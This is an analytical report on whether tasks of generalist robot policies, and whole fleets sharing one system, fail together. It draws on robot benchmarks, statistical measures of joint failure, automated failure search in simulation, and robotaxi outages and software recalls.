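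They tried to repair the jointly trained OpenVLA-OFT by fine-tuning it on more than 20,000 new recordings, made by replaying old movements in altered scenes. Replaying works for a changed camera because the correct movement stays the same, but it doesn't work for a changed starting pose, so the new data included no changed starting poses. Success with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, with gains in all four groups of tasks. Success with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. One round of training thus repaired the camera weakness across many tasks, as one would hope with a shared model, but a developer would need new demonstrations to repair the starting-pose weakness.

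*Colosseum V2* tests a more varied set of 28 tasks, including hammering a nail and passing a bottle from one arm to the other. Morgan and colleagues compared π0.5 with ACT, a smaller policy trained from scratch. Visual changes lowered ACT's success by about 29 points and π0.5's by 8 to 10, perhaps because π0.5 had seen far more images in pretraining. But moving the objects cut π0.5's success by 12.9% on one-armed tasks and 51.4% on two-armed ones. Broad pretraining on images seems to help a policy handle changes in how a scene looks more than changes in how the arm must move. However, π0.5 succeeded in only 21.2% of one-armed and 12.6% of two-armed episodes even without changes, which weakens the comparison because its success rate had less room to fall than ACT's.

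### When several things change at once

After a hotel rearranges a room, the camera, lamp and objects may all be in new places. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT. Success was 57.3% with a changed camera and 39.1% with a changed starting pose. If the effects multiplied, success with both changes would be 22.4%, but it was 19.1%. Success was below the product of the two separate rates for all 15 pairs they tested, and the interaction was statistically significant in 12.

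In a more informative test, Sawada and Kasahara ran six policies on 400 configurations, using ten starting states for each of the forty LIBERO tasks. They tested each policy under six separate changes: camera, lighting, starting pose, image quality, wording, and errors in carrying out movements. They then applied all six together, with exactly the same settings, and repeated the whole procedure at three strengths.

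They compare three numbers. $S_{\text{indep}}$ is the product of the six separate success rates, $S_{\text{conj}}$ is the share of configurations that succeed under every change separately, and $S_{\text{sim}}$ is the success rate with all changes together. The gap between prediction and result then splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{sim}} - S_{\text{indep}} = (S_{\text{conj}} - S_{\text{indep}}) + (S_{\text{sim}} - S_{\text{conj}})$$

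As an illustration of the first bracket, if two changes each spoil 25 of 100 configurations, 75 survive both changes when the spoiled configurations are the same and only 50 when they are all different. The product predicts 56. In the five policies for which Sawada and Kasahara plot this, $S_{\text{conj}}$ was higher than the product at every strength, so the changes tended to spoil the same configurations. Some of this overlap is expected, because a configuration that fails under normal conditions will probably fail under all six changes, and the product counts that failure six times. For a policy with a normal success rate of 96.7% that no change affected, the product would be only 82%.

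The second bracket doesn't show how many individual outcomes differ. At medium strength, 54 of OpenVLA-OFT's 400 configurations succeeded under each change separately but failed under all six together. Another 55 failed under at least one separate change but succeeded under the combination. More than a quarter of the outcomes differed, yet the two success rates were only 0.25 percentage points apart.

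The failures that matter most to a hotel are those that appear only when changes are combined. VLA-JEPA, another of the six policies, failed in 52 of the 400 configurations when all the changes were mild. In 39 of those 52, it had succeeded under each change separately. Testing one change at a time would therefore have missed three quarters of these failures.

Some of the unexpected successes may be luck, since three of the policies choose their movements partly at random. Suppose a policy succeeded 95% of the time regardless of the changes. In about a quarter of configurations, it would fail at least one of the six separate runs and then succeed in the combined one. In only about 4% would it succeed in all six separate runs and then fail the combined one. π0.5 did the latter in 20% of configurations at medium strength, so luck is unlikely to explain most of these failures.

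*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on selected combinations of changes. The average robustness score fell from 16.5 to 2.9 as the combinations went from covering one category of change to three. Fine-tuning π0.5 on data chosen based on its weaknesses raised its score on one combination by 31.8 points, while fine-tuning it on the single changes from LIBERO-Plus raised it by 10.9. Training on each disturbance separately may therefore leave much of the combined problem unsolved.

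### Do models share a weakness, or do one model's tasks fail together?

The 58% success rate under camera changes is an average over six systems and forty tasks. It shows that several models have trouble with camera changes, but not that a moved camera disrupts all of a robot's tasks. For any one model, it could mean that every task works about half the time, or that half the tasks always work and the rest never do.

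When a hotel chooses a backup robot, it matters whether the backup's model shares the main model's weaknesses. If motion blur stops a main robot running π0.5, a spare running TBD-VLA could probably take over, but a delay in the hotel's network would impair both robots.

Models derived from the same base model can look more alike than unrelated models would. Half of the ten models in *LIBERO-Plus* are OpenVLA or derive from it. One of them, RIPT-VLA, is OpenVLA-OFT trained further with reinforcement learning. In all four groups of tasks, the two scored within 5 points of each other under camera and starting-pose changes, but they differed by up to 20 points under lighting changes. The further training was also on LIBERO tasks, so this comparison doesn't show how much of a weakness would remain after fine-tuning for a different job.

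Testing whether one model's tasks fail together requires results for each task, but Fei and colleagues report results for groups of ten tasks. The table covers three models that use one checkpoint for all forty tasks.

| Model | Change | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Starting pose | 6.6% | 8.3% | 5.6% | 3.6% |
| π0 | Camera | 17.8% | 22.2% | 12.3% | 3.8% |
| π0 | Lighting | 89.7% | 90.9% | 84.2% | 74.5% |
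| OpenVLA-OFT, trained jointly | Starting pose | 19.7% | 18.1% | 17.1% | 31.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained jointly | Camera | 55.3% | 70.2% | 56.6% | 41.0% |
| π0-FAST | Camera | 87.2% | 72.0% | 70.8% | 33.2% |
| π0-FAST | Lighting | 37.0% | 71.0% | 95.3% | 91.6% |

If each task had about the same number of episodes, changing the starting pose made π0 fail more often than it succeeded on at least 37 of the 40 tasks, though it normally succeeded in 94% of episodes. This follows from the group averages. One group averaged 8.3% over ten tasks, so at most one of them can have had a success rate above 50%. The same is true of the Spatial and Goal groups, and no task in the Long group can have been above 50%. The same calculation for the jointly trained OpenVLA-OFT gives at least 25 of 40 tasks.

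The camera results for OpenVLA-OFT are harder to interpret, because averages between 41% and 70% are compatible with many patterns. The π0-FAST results show that lighting changes are not always harmless and camera changes are not always harmful. Changed lighting hurt the model badly in the Spatial group and hardly at all in the Goal group, while a changed camera did most damage to the long tasks. Fei and colleagues also removed test variants that all or most models solved, which makes the models look weaker, and probably more alike, than they would on an unfiltered set.

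Even a complete list of success rates per task wouldn't show whether the tasks fail together. If a hotel robot has one outside camera and someone bumps it, the view changes for every task. The benchmarks average over many camera positions. Suppose each task succeeds in 58% of them. If the size of the shift decides the outcome, all the tasks might work in the same 58% of positions and fail in the other 42%. But if each task has its own weak positions, most shifts would stop some tasks and very few would stop them all.

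To tell these cases apart, a tester has to apply the same shift to every task and count how many fail together. Sawada and Kasahara used the same ten camera settings at each strength for all forty tasks and published the outcome of every episode, so their data allow this count. Their paper pools the outcomes across tasks, so it doesn't report how many tasks failed under each camera setting.

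## How much testing would show that tasks fail together?

Suppose the hotel's supplier tests two policies on ten tasks under five conditions: normal light, dim light, a turned camera, a cluttered counter and a slow network. The steady policy completes eight of the ten tasks in each condition. The all-or-nothing policy completes all ten in four conditions and none with the turned camera. Both succeed in 40 of 50 episodes, or 80%.

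Hotel staff would soon notice the difference, because the steady policy always leaves them two jobs to cover, while the all-or-nothing policy leaves them none until a cleaner bumps a camera and all ten jobs fail.

If the steady policy fails at a different pair of tasks in each condition, then every task fails in one condition out of five under either policy, so success rates per task can't distinguish the two.

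Published averages can also hide a simpler pattern: failures concentrated in particular tasks. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid by writing code. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts. It did very well on the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks but never got any laundry into the washing machine. The mix of tasks can also decide which model comes first. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, GPT-6 Astra briefly led another benchmark because enough of the benchmark's 42 tasks rewarded general knowledge over precise movement. Success rates for each task would reveal both patterns, but not the turned camera.

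### Two measures of joint failure

Suppose the supplier tests the robot on folding towels and carrying cups with the camera in 20 positions. The robot fails with the towels in 4 positions, with the cups in 5, and with both in 3. It therefore fails with the cups in 75% of the positions where it fails with the towels (3 of 4), compared with 25% of all positions (5 of 20). The first rate is 3 times the second. For two tasks, this ratio equals the measure $H$ that Bommasani and colleagues used for models that fail the same person.

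The other measure is the correlation between the failures of tasks A and B:

$$\rho_{AB} = \frac{\Pr(A \text{ and } B \text{ fail}) - p_A\,p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of conditions in which each task fails. The correlation is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the tasks fail in exactly the same conditions. For the towels and cups, it is (0.15 − 0.05) / √(0.16 × 0.1875), or about 0.58.

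Each measure can mislead if used alone. If the cups failed in all 20 positions, the chance of a cup failure given a towel failure would be 100%, but only because the cups were too hard for the robot. So one has to compare the 75% with the cups' ordinary failure rate. The correlation can look too small when one task fails much more often than the other. If the towels fail in 1% of positions and the cups in 50%, the correlation is only 0.1 even if the cups fail every time the towels do.

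Both measures distinguish between the two policies described at the start of this section. When the all-or-nothing policy fails at one task, it has a 100% chance of failing at any other, and the correlation is 1. The steady policy fails at a different pair of tasks each time. When it fails at one task, its chance of failing at each of the others averages 11%, below the ordinary 20%, and the average correlation is about −0.11.

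Some policies choose their movements partly at random, so the supplier should run each task several times in each condition. If a turned camera makes all ten tasks fail half the time, about five will fail in a single round of tests, and a different set may fail in the next. Someone who saw one round could easily conclude that the camera affects only half the tasks.

### When 1,000 trials are worth 170

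If a policy passes every test, its failure rate could still be above zero. A policy that fails with probability $p$ gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So 1,000 independent trials without a failure suggest a failure rate of at most about 0.3%.

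If some trials fail, the range of plausible success rates can be wide. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* gives the example of a policy that succeeds in 90% of 70 runs. Its true success rate could be from 80.5% to 95.9%, and it takes 1,030 runs to narrow the range to about two percentage points either side. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) surveyed 13 papers and found that they typically used only 10 to 20 trials per condition, and that none reported confidence intervals. He names Toyota's trial, which had 50 real episodes per condition, as the one recent exception.

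These calculations assume independent trials. If the supplier runs 50 trials in one room with one camera position, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the fiftieth adds less information than the first. A standard correction for groups of $m$ trials with correlation $\rho$ is

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The table applies it to 1,000 trials without a failure, assuming a correlation of 0.1.

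| Arrangement of the 1,000 trials | Worth about | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 conditions, 1 trial in each | 1,000 independent trials | 0.3% |
| 200 conditions, 5 trials in each | 710 | 0.4% |
| 20 conditions, 50 trials in each | 170 | 1.8% |

These bounds are approximate because they apply a correction derived from the variance of an average to a test without failures. The correlation is also assumed, since 1,000 successes contain no information about how failures cluster. If the condition completely determined the outcome, the 20 groups would count as only 20 trials, and the bound would be about 14%.

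If the 50 trials in each group cover 50 different tasks, $\rho$ is roughly the average correlation between the tasks' failures, which is what the supplier wants to know. A supplier who counts all 1,000 trials as independent has therefore already assumed that the tasks don't fail together.

Testing in more conditions is a better way to find joint failures than running more trials in each one. Suppose 2% of the conditions in the hotel stop every task, perhaps because low sun is shining on a wet counter. The supplier needs to sample about 149 conditions to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one of these. Testing all twenty tasks in each condition would take 2,980 episodes. Testing just two would take 298 and would be as likely to find a condition that stops every task. When both tasks fail, the supplier can try the other eighteen in that condition. This shortcut works less well if a condition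 stops only half the tasks, because two tasks chosen at random would both fail less than a quarter of the time.

Measuring how strongly two tasks are linked takes more testing, because only the conditions in which the towel task fails can show how often the cup task fails with it. If the towel task fails in 10% of conditions, testing 100 conditions yields about ten useful ones. If the cup task fails in seven of those ten, the true chance that it fails when the towel task does could be anywhere from 40% to 89%, according to the interval Arkhangelskiy gives for seven out of ten.

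### Blinded tests on a real arm

PhAIL, short for Physical AI Leaderboard, is a benchmark run by Arkhangelskiy's company, Positronic Robotics. An operator fills a bin with wooden spoons, towels, scissors or batteries, and a robot arm has to move them one at a time to another bin. A scheduler picks the next model at random, and the operator isn't told which one. Once the robot starts, the operator may intervene only to stop it for safety.

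Instead of a single success rate, PhAIL measures how long each item takes and calculates the share that the robot has placed by time $t$:

$$F(t) = \Pr(T \le t)$$

If the robot drops an item and can't recover it, $T$ is infinite for that item. The curve then levels off below 100%, and the gap is the share of items the robot will never place. An item still waiting when time runs out counts as unfinished, since the robot might have placed it later.

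A curve like this contains more information than any one score, and the choice of score can decide which model ranks first. In Arkhangelskiy's data, GR00T N1.6 placed 51% of items within 30 seconds, compared with 47% for π0.5 and 44% for ACT. But π0.5 was narrowly ahead on overall speed relative to a person operating the same arm by remote control, and ACT had the highest chance of placing an item faster than that person did.

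*Introducing PhAIL*, the company's announcement, also gives the average time between failures or human assists. The table shows the announcement's results as of the March 2026 launch.

| Who or what controls the arm | Items moved per hour | Items completed | Time between failures or assists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by remote control | 330 | 100% | not given |
| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 minutes |
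| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 minutes |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 minutes |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 minutes |

The best robot model had reportedly reached 71.2% by November 2026, compared with 94.7% for a person operating the arm. The person's score was 100% at launch, so the conditions or the scoring have probably changed, and the rise in the best model's score from 48.5% may not all be progress.

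PhAIL tests only one kind of job, so its scores can't show whether different kinds of tasks fail together. Epoch AI noted in a February 2026 review of robot reliability that most demonstrations use robots tuned for particular tasks in particular settings, and that nobody should assume the skill transfers unless a test shows it. X Square, a Chinese robotics company, reports a score of 55.1% for its own model over 312 tasks that the model hadn't seen before, which cover far more kinds of work than PhAIL does. But this is the company's own figure, and an average could hide either of the patterns in the ten-task example.

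The average time between interventions is useful for planning staff, but like the success rate, it doesn't show whether failures happen together. Suppose each of the hotel's twenty robots needs help once an hour. If the calls come at different times, an attendant gets one about every three minutes. If all the robots stop together, the attendant gets twenty calls at once and then none for an hour. In both cases, each robot averages one hour between interventions.

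PhAIL does include a small shared disturbance. The testers vary which side the outside camera and one of the bins are on, and in some arrangements the other bin partly blocks the camera's view. In those arrangements, GR00T's completion rate fell from 57.8% to 35.6%, while π0.5's fell only from 51.1% to 45.0%. These rates combine all four kinds of object, but the testers record the arrangement for every episode, so someone could check whether the blocked view lowers the rate for spoons, towels, scissors and batteries alike. With only four arrangements and one kind of job, though, the result would be weak evidence about a hotel robot.

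A correlation of 0.1 may also be too low for trials that are very alike. In these data, the times for different items within a single episode had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.71. Arkhangelskiy estimates that the roughly 4.4 placements in an average episode were worth about two independent ones in his comparisons between models. Trials that share only a room are probably less correlated, since items in one episode share almost everything, including their starting layout.

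### Choosing the most informative conditions

A tester can save trials by using earlier results to choose the next condition. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tried this on a real robot with three tasks. They varied the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid and used three table heights and three camera viewpoints, for up to 1,089 combinations per task. They ran more than 700 trials on each task to check the method's predictions.

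The method starts with a few random trials. A statistical model then predicts the robot's score in every untested combination and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. One of the models they tried, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar conditions lead to similar scores. It measures the similarity of conditions $x$ and $x'$ as

$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\sum_i \frac{(x_i-x'_i)^2}{\ell_i^2}\right)$$

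The scale $\ell_i$, which the model learns from the trials, shows how far one can change factor $i$ before an earlier result stops being informative. If table height hardly matters, its scale becomes large, and one trial covers all three heights. The program picks the combination that should reduce the model's uncertainty the most, a person runs that trial, and the cycle repeats. With a budget of 100 trials, this typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with random testing.

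Liao and colleagues estimate performance on one task at a time. To look for joint failures, one could add the task to their model as another factor. A failed towel trial with the camera at the back would then raise the predicted chance of a cup failure from the same viewpoint. The supplier would still have to run some cup trials from that viewpoint, because the prediction might come only from the model's assumption that the tasks are alike.

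Trials chosen this way are not a random sample of the conditions in the hotel, so the 3/n rule doesn't apply to them. Any estimate of the failure rate then depends on the statistical model being right.

### Searching for failures automatically

In simulation, a program can look for failures without a person setting up each trial. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Q-DEG, which adjusts 25 numbers that set the positions of objects, the camera, the lighting and the colours. If a change would contradict the instruction, for example by moving a bowl away from the plate it should be next to, the program moves the objects back just far enough to match the instruction again.

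A search for high failure rates alone might find one bad camera angle and return a hundred slight variations of it. Q-DEG avoids this by recording the policy's internal activity at the start of each run and using it to sort settings into a grid of cells. It then tries to maximize

$$\sum_{\text{cells}} \max_{\theta \in \text{cell}} \hat{P}_{\text{fail}}(\theta)$$

where $\hat{P}_{\text{fail}}(\theta)$ is the failure rate over four runs in setting $\theta$. Only the worst setting in each cell counts, so another variation of the same camera angle adds nothing unless it causes more failures. The search does better by finding a setting that affects the policy in a different way. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on their own successful runs in these settings, which made them more robust than fine-tuning on runs from two simpler searches.

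Q-DEG would need two changes to find joint failures. It keeps the instruction fixed, so each search covers only one task. It also gives a setting a score of zero if all four runs fail. This suits Zhao and colleagues' purpose, because such a setting provides no successful run to learn from and may be impossible for any robot. But a turned camera that makes every task fail every time would also score zero, so the search would not favor it. A search for joint failures could instead run several tasks in each setting and score the setting by how many fail. A person could then operate the simulated arm in the worst settings to check that the tasks are still possible.

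Even with those changes, the search would show only that such conditions exist. The hotel would need random trials, or records from its own rooms, to find out how often they occur.

### Has anyone measured joint failure?

No published test appears to report how often one policy's tasks fail together under the same condition. Several recent benchmarks come close by examining what failures have in common.

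*RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) pairs normal and disturbed runs of household tasks and records the first step the robot leaves incomplete. When the testers rotated the camera, failures in soaking a pan and rinsing a sink mostly began at the third step, whereas failures in washing lettuce began at the first or second. A shared cause can therefore produce different errors in different tasks, and a supplier who looked only for identical errors might miss it.

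*Embodied First Exam* (2026) groups failures by the kind of step instead. Steps that usually involve grasping, carrying and releasing an object failed 36% of the time with one hand or gripper, and 52% with two arms. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), π0.5 failed in 125 of 150 trials, and in 86 of those the first error it couldn't recover from was choosing the wrong object. One weakness therefore seems to account for more than two thirds of the failures. Testing whether this weakness stops many tasks at the same moment or different tasks at different times would require a comparison under matched conditions.

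Sawada and Kasahara's published outcomes would allow such a comparison, but they cover only ten camera settings at each strength. Even if none of the ten made all forty LIBERO tasks fail, up to 26% of camera settings at that strength could still do so, by the same 95% standard as before.

Shared defects in updates are even harder to measure. Ando points out in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* that existing robot benchmarks don't systematically test whether a developer can update a system without making it worse. In such a test, each release counts as one condition, however many episodes the supplier runs on it. A supplier with monthly releases would need more than twelve years to make 149, and by then the early ones would be weak evidence about the current model.

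## What has happened when a whole fleet ran the same system?

Robotaxis are the best-documented case of many machines running shared software, because a stalled car blocks a road and brings in the police, the press and regulators. They are an imperfect guide to generalist robots because each robotaxi performs only one task. We can learn from their record what can happen when one system serves a whole fleet, but not whether a hotel's towel and cup jobs would fail together. Some of the faults were also outside the learned model. One of the events below began with a power cut, and another probably began with a lost connection.

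| Event | Kind of failure | What the cars shared | Cars involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, Wuhan, March 2026 | Simultaneous stoppage | Probably a link to the company's cloud | More than 100 |
| Waymo, San Francisco, December 2025 | Overload of a shared human backup | A rule for requesting help, and the staff who answered | 829 in the affected area |
| Waymo recall, June 2026 | Latent defect in every unit | Driving software | 3,871 |
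| Zoox recall, July 2026 | Latent defect in every unit | Driving software | 105 |

### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. The police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). They later reported a "system malfunction" involving more than 100 cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Some passengers could open the doors but were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports of people stuck for nearly two hours. The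 police reported no injuries, although Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) mentions videos of some cars being hit from behind.

The most specific explanation comes from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, whose *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stoppage to a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, after which each car followed its "minimal risk" rule and stopped where it was. This is not an official finding, but it fits a passenger's account in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), in which a customer-service agent blamed a network fault. The city's transport bureau promised in April to publish its conclusions. FintecDaily writes that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause as of 5 September.

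If the explanation is right, the cars may have driven well until the connection failed. Stopping is a sensible rule when one car has a problem, because other drivers can go around it and a technician can fetch it. When a hundred cars stop within minutes of each other, they block main roads and all need a technician at once. Some passengers also had trouble getting help. One said that the emergency button repeatedly disconnected him and that customer service answered only after more than 20 calls, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). It isn't clear whether too many people were calling or the same fault had affected the phone system.

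Baidu operated hundreds of robotaxis in Wuhan, so the fault may have left many of them unaffected. Nobody outside the company can calculate the share affected without knowing how many were on the road that evening.

The suspension that followed affected all of them. Apollo Go stopped taking orders throughout the city and resumed only in early August, in a few outlying districts. China also stopped issuing new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, so competitors with unrelated software could not add cars or expand to new cities.

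A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, addresses the suspected weakness. According to 凤凰网, it requires a car that loses its connection or its remote helpers to handle the situation sensibly with its onboard system. A robot that gets its movements from a hosted model would need a similar fallback.

### A blackout in San Francisco and a queue for human help

On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights in nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. If a car's software had low confidence that it was safe to proceed, the car could send a remote employee a request for confirmation, and it waited for the reply.

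Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

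The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, almost two per car. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, so employees or others had to move a car in fewer than 64 cases. Waymo says many things can cause a two-minute stop, including ordinary traffic, but doesn't give a separate count for dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day. The driving software therefore seems to have handled most of the blackout, and the weak point was the staff that all the cars shared.

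A simple model shows how abruptly such a backup can fail. Suppose 800 cars share 15 remote helpers, who take half a minute per question, and each moving car asks a question every 40 minutes. (These numbers are invented.) The helpers receive about 20 questions a minute and can answer 30, so only about ten cars are stationary at any time. Then a blackout makes every moving car ask once every 10 minutes. Questions now arrive at up to 80 a minute, and a queue forms. Waiting cars don't ask anything new, so the queue stops growing when the cars that are still moving ask only as many questions as the helpers can answer:

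$$\frac{N-W}{T} = \frac{c}{s} \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = N - \frac{cT}{s}$$

Here $N$ is the number of cars, $W$ the number waiting, $T$ the time a moving car drives between questions, $c$ the number of helpers, and $s$ the time per answer. With these numbers, $W$ is 800 − 300 = 500, and each car waits about 17 minutes. Asking four times as often leaves fifty times as many cars standing still. The change is sudden because a lasting queue forms only when $T$ falls below $Ns/c$, about 27 minutes here.

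Staffing remote support for an average day is not enough when a blackout disrupts all the cars at once. In Rausand and Lundteigen's terms, the outage was the root cause, and the rule for when cars contact remote staff was a coupling factor. The failure then grew in a way that looked more like a cascade. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. The outage also cut power at some of Waymo's own facilities, so the company had begun calling cars back to the depot at about 3 p.m.

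Going by the formula, an operator could take cars off the road, have each car request help less often, or add helpers. Waymo took cars off the road that evening. It has since set up an alert for sudden surges in requests so that it can act sooner. It can also now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation. The company says it introduced the confirmation rule out of caution when it first deployed its cars and is now adapting the rule to a larger fleet.

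Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants regulators to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to the Cyprus Mail. She and Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, think operators should need further permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. This seems reasonable, since larger fleets need more helpers during such a failure, and a company has little commercial reason to pay people who are idle the rest of the time. Koopman described the blackout as only a warning compared with what could happen in an earthquake.

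Having cars request human help less often makes them less dependent on a shared human backup, but it also removes some of the checks on their shared software. If the cars stop requesting help and the software is wrong about when to cross, every car in the fleet may make the same mistake with nobody there to correct it.

### The same defect in every car

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its cars files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). If the defect is in software, the resulting "recall" can be an update, and the cars don't have to go to a garage.

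Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 driving systems and estimates that 100% of them had the defect. Under some circumstances, the cars could enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed. They either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

Every car in the fleet had the defect, but most presumably never met the conditions that triggered it. The report describes 13 entries into construction zones, or about one for every 300 cars, though it also mentions other events without counting them. Twelve of the 13 entries happened on just two days, with five in Phoenix on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. An average failure rate per mile would hide this clustering.

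The chronology also shows that a repair can miss part of a shared defect. After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet recognised and responded to closures. A month later, the Bay Area cars entered closed lanes in a different way, by driving between the cones that separated those lanes from the open one. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall on 8 June, and began installing new software on 16 June. By 29 June, every car capable of driving without a person had it. Installation took 13 of the 79 days since the first event in the report, so most of the time went into understanding the problem and finding a repair that worked.

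Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a similar recall in May over flooded lanes. On faster roads, a car could detect water that might be too deep to cross but only slow down instead of stopping.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled a smaller fleet after a single incident. On 20 June 2026, one of its empty cars came to heavy smoke that hid a fire scene, with no cones blocking the way. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) lists all 105 driverless robotaxis that the company operated on public roads, again with an estimated 100% defective. The Star's *Zoox recalls robotaxis after incident at smoky scene of fire* (2026) notes that the recall did not cover the company's separate test fleet.

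Zoox says it has experienced no other event of this kind, but this offers limited reassurance because the report doesn't include how often its cars have encountered heavy smoke. Earlier in July, NHTSA had warned the whole industry about emergency scenes. Its administrator wrote that these "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", according to Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*.

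Latent defects like these usually show up in one car or a few cars at a time, because the trigger, such as a fire or a row of cones, is in one place. The risk of many cars failing at once depends on how widespread the trigger can be. Smoke from a large wildfire could cover the whole service area, and a storm could flood many roads on the same afternoon.

It is unclear how much learned models contributed to these defects. Both companies left the form's cause field blank, and Waymo's description of misplaced priorities could refer to a trained network, hand-written rules, or a mixture of the two. The distinction hardly affects how a defect spreads, since copies of a rule are as identical as copies of a set of weights. It matters more for the repair, because an engineer can often correct a rule without changing anything else, while retraining can damage skills that worked before.

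The shared software also made these defects easy to remove once a fix was available. Zoox responded to one car's encounter with smoke by releasing an update to all 105 affected cars on 15 July, 25 days later. A bad update would spread just as easily, which is why companies release updates in stages.

### Ninety-six robots and one policy

None of these four events involved household, warehouse or humanoid robots, so they can't show whether a shared policy has ever made many of those robots fail at once. Such a failure might well go unrecorded. If twenty laundry robots stopped in twenty different basements, they wouldn't block traffic, and each owner might assume that only their own machine was broken.

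*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) provides the closest thing to a detailed fleet record. It describes an experiment in which 96 two-armed AgiBot robots packed phones into boxes for a day while a shared policy learned from their attempts. The policy was π0, fine-tuned for this one task, and it ran on cloud servers connected to the site by a single link.

The robots completed 9,834 episodes between 10:37 and 18:30, with an hour's break for lunch. The researchers recorded 30 faults on 22 robots, counting a fault each time a robot dropped out of the work. Failed episodes, such as when a robot put the charger in the wrong compartment, didn't count as faults. Nineteen faults began in computers or networks, for example when a computer ran out of memory. Nine began in the hardware, such as a joint or a battery. In the other two, the robot wasn't ready, for instance because it was switched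 off.

Robots 44 to 47 all stopped within two minutes when a host computer ran out of memory, and they did not return that day. The researchers counted faults that began within two minutes of each other as one event, which reduced the 30 faults to 19 events. By a rough calculation, only about four of the 30 faults would have begun within two minutes of the previous one if they had all started at random times. Eleven did, so shared causes were probably common even among faults that the study classes as local.

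These events had little effect on the rest of the fleet. In the ten minutes after a typical event, the robots completed 99% as many episodes as in the ten minutes before, and the figure never fell below 88%. The fleet lost 1.3% of its working time to all the faults combined. The control system limited the disruption by restarting only the failed robot's software. It also labelled every message with the process it belonged to. Without the label, a restarted robot might have carried out a movement that the server had computed for the earlier process, even though the scene had since changed.

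To see how much this containment was worth, the researchers replayed the day's records as if the system had worked differently.

| Design | Episodes completed, compared with the actual run |
|---|---|
| Only the failed robot restarts (actual run) | 100% |
| All robots restart after each fault event, taking 2 minutes | 92% |
| All robots restart, taking 5 minutes | 86% |
| All robots restart, taking 10 minutes | 74% |
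| Every robot must finish an episode before the policy updates | 33% |

Faults explain only a little of the loss in the last row, although that row looks like the strongest argument for independence. Most of the loss came from fast robots waiting for slow ones. When the researchers replaced the pauses that overlapped a fault with ordinary pauses, the figure rose only from 33% to 42%.

Restarting everything also gets worse as the fleet grows. If each of $N$ robots causes fault events at a rate $\lambda$, and each event stops the whole fleet for a time $t$, the share of time left for work is

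$$A = \frac{1}{1 + N\lambda t}$$

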